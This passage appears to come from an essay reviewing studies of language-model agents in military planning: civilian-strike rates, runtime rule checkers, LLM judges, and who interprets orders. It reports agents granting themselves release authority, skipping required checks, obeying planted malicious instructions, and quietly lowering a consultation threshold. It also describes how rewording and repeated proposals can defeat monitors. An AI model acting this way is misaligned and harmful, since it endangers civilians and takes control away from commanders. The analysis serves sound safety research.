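Each of three models played 30 simulations. LLaMA-3.1 committed at least one breach in two thirds of them, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. Since six nations could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, those strikes may be as little as 1.4% of its choices. A model can therefore choose lawfully almost every time and still break the rule in most simulations. Civilian strikes became more common as a simulation went on, from 2.5% of the first four turns to 25.3% of the last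 five. Drinkall cautions that the menu of actions may have encouraged violence, because half of the options were strikes.

The prompt told the models to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but it contained no rules of engagement, so the benchmark measures what the models do without them. Deleting the five civilian strikes from the menu would reduce the breach rate to zero. It would leave the strikes on power stations, ports and other sites with both civilian and military uses, which averaged between 15 and 17 per simulation. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on the circumstances, so deleting those too would not fix the problem.

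Both benchmarks describe the models of their time, and newer ones may comply more often. A higher compliance rate would still be a rate.

### The same rules, written and enforced

Neither the two benchmarks nor the checkpoint study compares written rules with enforced ones. *SOCpilot* (2026) comes closest, in civilian cybersecurity. Language models received the same policy text and proposed responses to computer intrusions, but they broke the policy at different rates. A program with fixed rules then removed the violations from the same proposals, which brought every model's rate close to zero while the plans still covered their tasks. All the violations concerned two rules that require someone's approval for an action. Software can easily check whether an approval exists, so the result provides little evidence about rules such as proportionality.

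*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) formally specifies rules for a military staff agent that arranges casualty evacuations by calling software tools. In one example, the agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible by itself, but the amended manifest mentions ammunition, and carrying ammunition under a medical marking misuses the protective emblem.

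A checker that examined one call at a time would miss this. The checker Kekatos and colleagues use stores earlier calls, tracks where aircraft and records are, and searches the text of documents. It tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and allows the call only if the result breaks no rule.

The researchers tested the checker with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in 12 missions per condition. Without the checker, the model reached a forbidden state in one ordinary mission and in six missions where the researchers had planted a malicious instruction. With the checker, it never did, but zero violations in 12 missions is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 24%. The checker also refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary mission, so it interfered with the model's work even when nobody was trying to cause harm.

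A larger test compared enforced rules with no rules, using a scripted planner in 400 missions. With enforcement, violations fell from 77% to zero, and the share of missions in which the planner delivered the casualty's record fell from 100% to 85%. In the 60 missions it abandoned, the planner could not reach any facility that was allowed to receive the record, so failing was the right result. Because the scripted planner did not know the rules, the test does not show how well a capable model would have done with the same rules in its prompt.

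Enforcement also had two gaps. Three tools could place a casualty record in a forbidden location without passing the location check. The agent could also grant itself the authority it needed to release a record, just as a drone rewarded only for approved strikes might forge an approval. Kekatos and colleagues closed both gaps, the second by accepting approvals only from someone other than the agent. They conclude that correct rules are not enough if even one tool can produce a forbidden effect without a check.

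A refusal can also guide the planner. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), which pairs a language model with a formally verified plan, the model tried to skip a required check. The guard blocked the call and returned a list of available actions, and the model then corrected itself.

### A judge that is also a language model

Kekatos and colleagues search text for a fixed list of words, and they acknowledge that rewording a document would defeat the search. The checkpoint rules present the same difficulty. One limits the machines to observing and reporting if noncombatants are suspected to be present. A logic engine can apply this rule only after something else has decided that noncombatants may be present. A language model can infer this itself from a report of "a family selling fruit by the road".

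Its verdict is a prediction, though, and Li and colleagues measured how often such predictions are wrong. They compared five models with human experts on 27 cases. The models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time when they used the experts' checklists and 71.1% when they relied on their own legal judgement. These figures combine two kinds of error. The published rates fit a sample of 14 violations and 13 lawful decisions, which makes it possible to separate them:

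| Error | With expert checklists | With open legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Violation passed as lawful | 16% | 37% |
| Lawful decision rejected | 6% | 20% |

Suppose a planner breaks the law in 8% of its decisions, as the best model in WARBENCH did, and a judge with a checklist misses 16% of violations. If their errors are independent, about 1.3% of decisions are unlawful and pass the judge. If the judge misses exactly the violations that the planner fails to recognize, the figure stays at 8%. This could happen in the checkpoint system because the planner and the judge are the same model. If the judge is also given only the three retrieved rules, it is unlikely to detect a breach of the other 27.

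Repeated proposals raise the risk, as they do with a governor. If each attempt has an independent 16% chance of a miss, a reworded plan has about an even chance of passing within four attempts.

In AgentPolicyForge, a guard trained for the task reduced violations to about 8%, compared with 13% to 15% for the agent that had only the written policy. The guard also rejected fewer harmless requests. An 8% violation rate would still be far too high for decisions about lethal force.

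Kekatos and colleagues suggest a more modest role for an uncertain component. Their checker labels a violation found by word search as *presumptive*, and the designer chooses whether the software refuses such a call or passes it to a human operator. A language model used this way could refuse or refer calls that a fixed checker had allowed, but it could not approve anything the fixed checker had blocked. Its mistakes would either stop lawful plans or leave the fixed checks as the only protection.

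### Who interprets the order?

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, objects to leaving interpretation to the model at all. In the agents under discussion, a language model runs the *orchestration layer*, which plans steps, assigns sensors and decides when to ask a human. Davidovic writes that the model has to interpret even explicit instructions about when to consult someone, so authority over morally important choices moves from the commander to the machine.

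In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent is under orders to consult the commander whenever the identification of a vehicle is less than 95% certain. It remembers that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, and proceeds at a lower confidence level. That might be a sensible reading of the commander's wishes or a mistake, and the commander would not know that the agent had made the choice. Memory also complicates testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that an agent that retains information is a different test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change.

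Davidovic argues that even when a commander makes the final decision to strike, the commander may contribute little to the explanation of why that target was hit if a language model assembled the information behind the decision. Davidovic compares this to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out the alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the outcome. Davidovic also argues that real-time supervision doesn't solve the problem, because no human could keep up with the agent without another AI system, which would add its own interpretation.

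The best reply is to keep the model from interpreting the rules wherever possible. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that planners write the machine-enforced clauses into an ordinary operation order and that a legal officer review them. A clause that blocks any strike below 95% certainty would apply regardless of what the agent remembered about tree shade, provided the certainty figure came from a source the agent could not adjust. The commander and the lawyer would have interpreted the rules in advance. Davidovic accepts part of this reply by recommending orchestration elements that language models do not interpret.

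Fixed rules offer weaker protection when the language model supplies the facts they test. If an agent merges radar tracks, intercepted messages and patrol reports into the statement "enemy convoy, no civilians nearby", a fixed clause will test that statement and not the reports behind it. Commanders have always depended on staff officers to filter information, but a commander can question a staff officer, and a court can try one. Designers can reduce this dependence by making the clause check some facts against sources that bypass the model, such as a no-strike list or a separate sensor. For the remaining facts, the commander relies on the model's reading of the evidence, even if software enforces every rule exactly as the lawyer approved it.
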